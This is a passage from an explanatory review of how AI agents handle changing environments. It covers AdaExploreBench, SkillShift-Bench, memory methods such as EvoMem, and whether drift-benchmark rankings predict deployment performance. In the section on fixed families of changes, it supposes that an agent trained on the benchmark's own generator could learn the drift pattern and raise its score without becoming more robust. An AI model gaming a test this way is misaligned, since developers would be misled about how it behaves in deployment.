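The change still lowered Sol's scores. The six strongest models lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after it, and by the last two batches each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. DeepSeek scored five points above Sol's ceiling with a fixed rule, so higher scores were possible on this task. Sol may have stopped probing too soon when nothing seemed wrong.

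Removing the drift swapped only the top two models. A developer who tested with a fixed rule would choose DeepSeek over Sol, the top model when the rule changed.

### Learned procedures on a changed site

Some web agents save action sequences that worked and reuse them as *skills*. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests what happens to these skills when a site changes, comparing four methods on 355 tasks. The agents learned on one version of a site, then attempted the same tasks on another. The sites ran GitLab (versions 12 and 16), the shop software Magento (versions 1 and 2) and WordPress (two visual themes).

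In further tests, the researchers restyled the pages and altered the underlying code that agents use to find buttons, or added a pop-up that blocked the page until the agent closed it. The success rates combine results from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025:

| Method | Original site | Original with pop-up | Changed site | Changed and restyled | Changed with pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
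| ASI | 53.7% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| AWM | 50.1% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 16.9% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |

The pop-up hurt performance more than the new version of the site did. It lowered ASI's score by 29 points on the original site, where everything ASI had learned was still correct. Moving to the changed site without a pop-up lowered the score by 12. The test conditions again affected the ranking, with ASI the best method on the original site but third best on the changed site with the pop-up.

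Outdated skills can't explain most of these losses. On the changed site with the pop-up, ASI used learned skills only 0.05 times per task, so at most one task in twenty involved a learned skill. All four methods rely on earlier experience in some form, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent without such experience would have done.

### Why agents fail after a change

One possible cause is that the agent doesn't notice the change. Wang and colleagues asked each agent which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3 percent of episodes overall. The rate was 66 percent for GPT-6-Luna, 54 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 22 percent for GPT-6-Sol.

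If a weak model gives the same answer after the change, it may have missed the change or may just be repeating a wrong guess. Repeated guessing is a less likely explanation for Qwen3.8-27B, which named an irrelevant number in only about 5 percent of its answers before the change. Much of its 12.9-point loss therefore probably comes from not noticing the change.

Agents also miss obvious signs when the environment has not drifted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit in which 29.5 percent of genuine failures involved repeating an action while the screen stayed the same.

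Other agents notice a change but keep acting on outdated beliefs. In one scheduling episode, the rule first called for stronger intervention when the production rate was falling, then reversed to call for it when the rate was rising. GPT-6-Sol correctly identified the newly relevant number. It had also run two probes that differed only in the production trend, and the results indicated the reversal. But it kept the old direction and chose the strongest intervention when production was falling fast, earning −0.33 when the best action would have earned 0.5. Across all eight models, agents recognized 34 percent of the replacements of the relevant number but only 11 percent of the reversals.

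In another test, Wang and colleagues let agents keep their record of completed cases. Six of the seven models improved, but Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points. It almost stopped repeating earlier probes, and the researchers suggest that it relied on cases from before the change.

Chen and colleagues found a similar failure on Magento. An agent had learned to add up the last five completed orders by opening the order list. On the new version, it immediately reported an old total without finding the list.

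An agent can also forget something that is still true. If a company updates its permissions for only some users, an agent that remembers only the latest rule can no longer help users on the older version. Xu and colleagues call this *state collapse*. EvoMem counters it by saving each old entry along with its replacement and the reason for the change. In SWE-Chain-Evo, it reduced the share of cases in which an agent broke previously working code from 9.1 to 6.3 percent, averaged over three models. The terminal results are weaker evidence about outdated memory because the agent there had no lasting memory until the researchers added EvoMem, so the gain reflects both having any memory and keeping old versions.

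The pop-up caused another kind of failure. In a recorded run, the agent detected that something was wrong and asked whether it could continue, but never closed the window.

Many agents hadn't properly learned the original rule. Even GPT-6-Sol named exactly the right three numbers in only 38 percent of its answers before the change. When the rule still changed but agents had access to the record of completed cases, the seven models' scores rose by an average of 10.3 points, about twice the gain from keeping the rule fixed. Lack of evidence was therefore a bigger problem than drift. Forcing agents to probe more didn't solve it. GPT-6-Luna tripled its probes but scored 2.8 points lower, perhaps because it chose uninformative ones.

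### Reaction without anticipation

These benchmarks mostly measure how well agents react to changes. In AdaExploreBench, the change comes without warning, and in SkillShift-Bench, the agent sees the new site only when it has to use it. Chen and colleagues' remedy is also reactive. At each step, it proposes up to two actions, checks whether the current page allows them and ranks them. This raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9 to 41.3 percent with the same skills.

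They also analyze an idealized learner that uses only recent data. The upper bound on its regret grows at about the rate that Besbes and colleagues found for bandits, and it holds even if the learner doesn't forecast the next change.

The exception is a group of 129 questions in PersonaMem-Evo in which the agent has to extend a pattern. For example, a user might enjoy hard hikes, avoid hiking after an injury and then take up gentle walks. The agent has to choose what would suit this user next.

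In a detailed analysis, an agent with ordinary memory answered 46.6 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. EvoMem raised this to 51.7 percent. But the ordinary memory contained all the necessary evidence for 92.2 percent of the questions, so most of the errors came from how the agent used the evidence.

### A fixed family of changes

A benchmark with designed drift lets the world change but still assumes a fixed family of changes. In AdaExploreBench, exactly one change happens in each episode, always near the middle, and it always consists of one replacement and one reversal. Wang and colleagues also provide 1,000 training episodes from the same generator. An agent trained on them could learn to start probing after the fifth batch and to look only for a replacement and a reversal, a subtler version of what the replay agent does. Its score would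 rise, but it might be no better at noticing that a supplier had changed a price list.

Developers could make this harder by training agents on some kinds of change and testing them on others. Wang and colleagues leave other kinds of change to future work.

The designers also decide how disruptive a change is. Wang and colleagues accept a new rule only if it alters the best action in 25 to 75 percent of cases, so the 27-point drop partly reflects that choice. Chen and colleagues show their pop-up once per episode, the mildest of the three schedules they built.

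*WorkWorlds* (2026) shows that the choice of test environment affects scores even without drift. When the researchers replaced a full simulated company with an environment built around each task, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 79.5 to 85.8 percent and Grok 4.6's from 65.3 to 78.1 percent. The ranking of the three models tested stayed the same.

SWE-Chain-Evo depends less on its designers' imagination because real programmers made the changes. But Xu and colleagues remove the agent's influence on later tasks by replacing its solution with the programmers' after each one. This makes each task a fair test, since earlier mistakes don't affect it, but a deployed coding agent has to build on code that contains its own shortcuts. The rule change in AdaExploreBench and the new site versions in SkillShift-Bench also happen regardless of what the agent does. All three benchmarks therefore test passive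 drift and provide little evidence about agents that change their own environment.

### Predicting results after release

A search found no study that tests whether agents' scores under deliberately introduced drift predict how well they do in deployment. The closest research examines whether ordinary benchmark scores carry over to new conditions.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) argues that agents' benchmark rankings often don't hold under other conditions, citing competitions in which the ranking changed between public and hidden tasks. He proposes choosing agents by *predictive validity*, the correlation between their ranking on a benchmark and their ranking under conditions outside it. So far this is a proposal with a plan for a pilot study.

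*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results for rankings. Across eight benchmarks, researchers predicted how agents would do from their results on a selection of tasks. Predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher under every test procedure. When the software connecting the model to its tools changed, predictions of the scores themselves explained 65 percent of the variation instead of 90. If drift had the same effect, a company could use a benchmark to choose an agent but not to estimate how often that agent would fail. However, the study didn't test drift, and in both AdaExploreBench and SkillShift-Bench, changing the conditions changed which agent came first.

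Benchmark designers know that fixed tests leave out changing conditions. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build other agents for companies to deploy, and its evaluation ends when the building agent submits its work. The paper leaves shifting requirements, maintenance and learning from live traffic to future work, although systems such as Lyft's and Cursor's already learn after deployment.

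To test whether agents' scores under designed drift predict their performance under real drift, researchers would have to score several agents, deploy all of them on similar work, and compare the rankings after the real environment had changed. Three agents would be too few, because a benchmark with no predictive value would still rank them correctly by chance one time in six. The deployment would also have to last long enough to include several unplanned changes, and by then developers may have replaced the agents.
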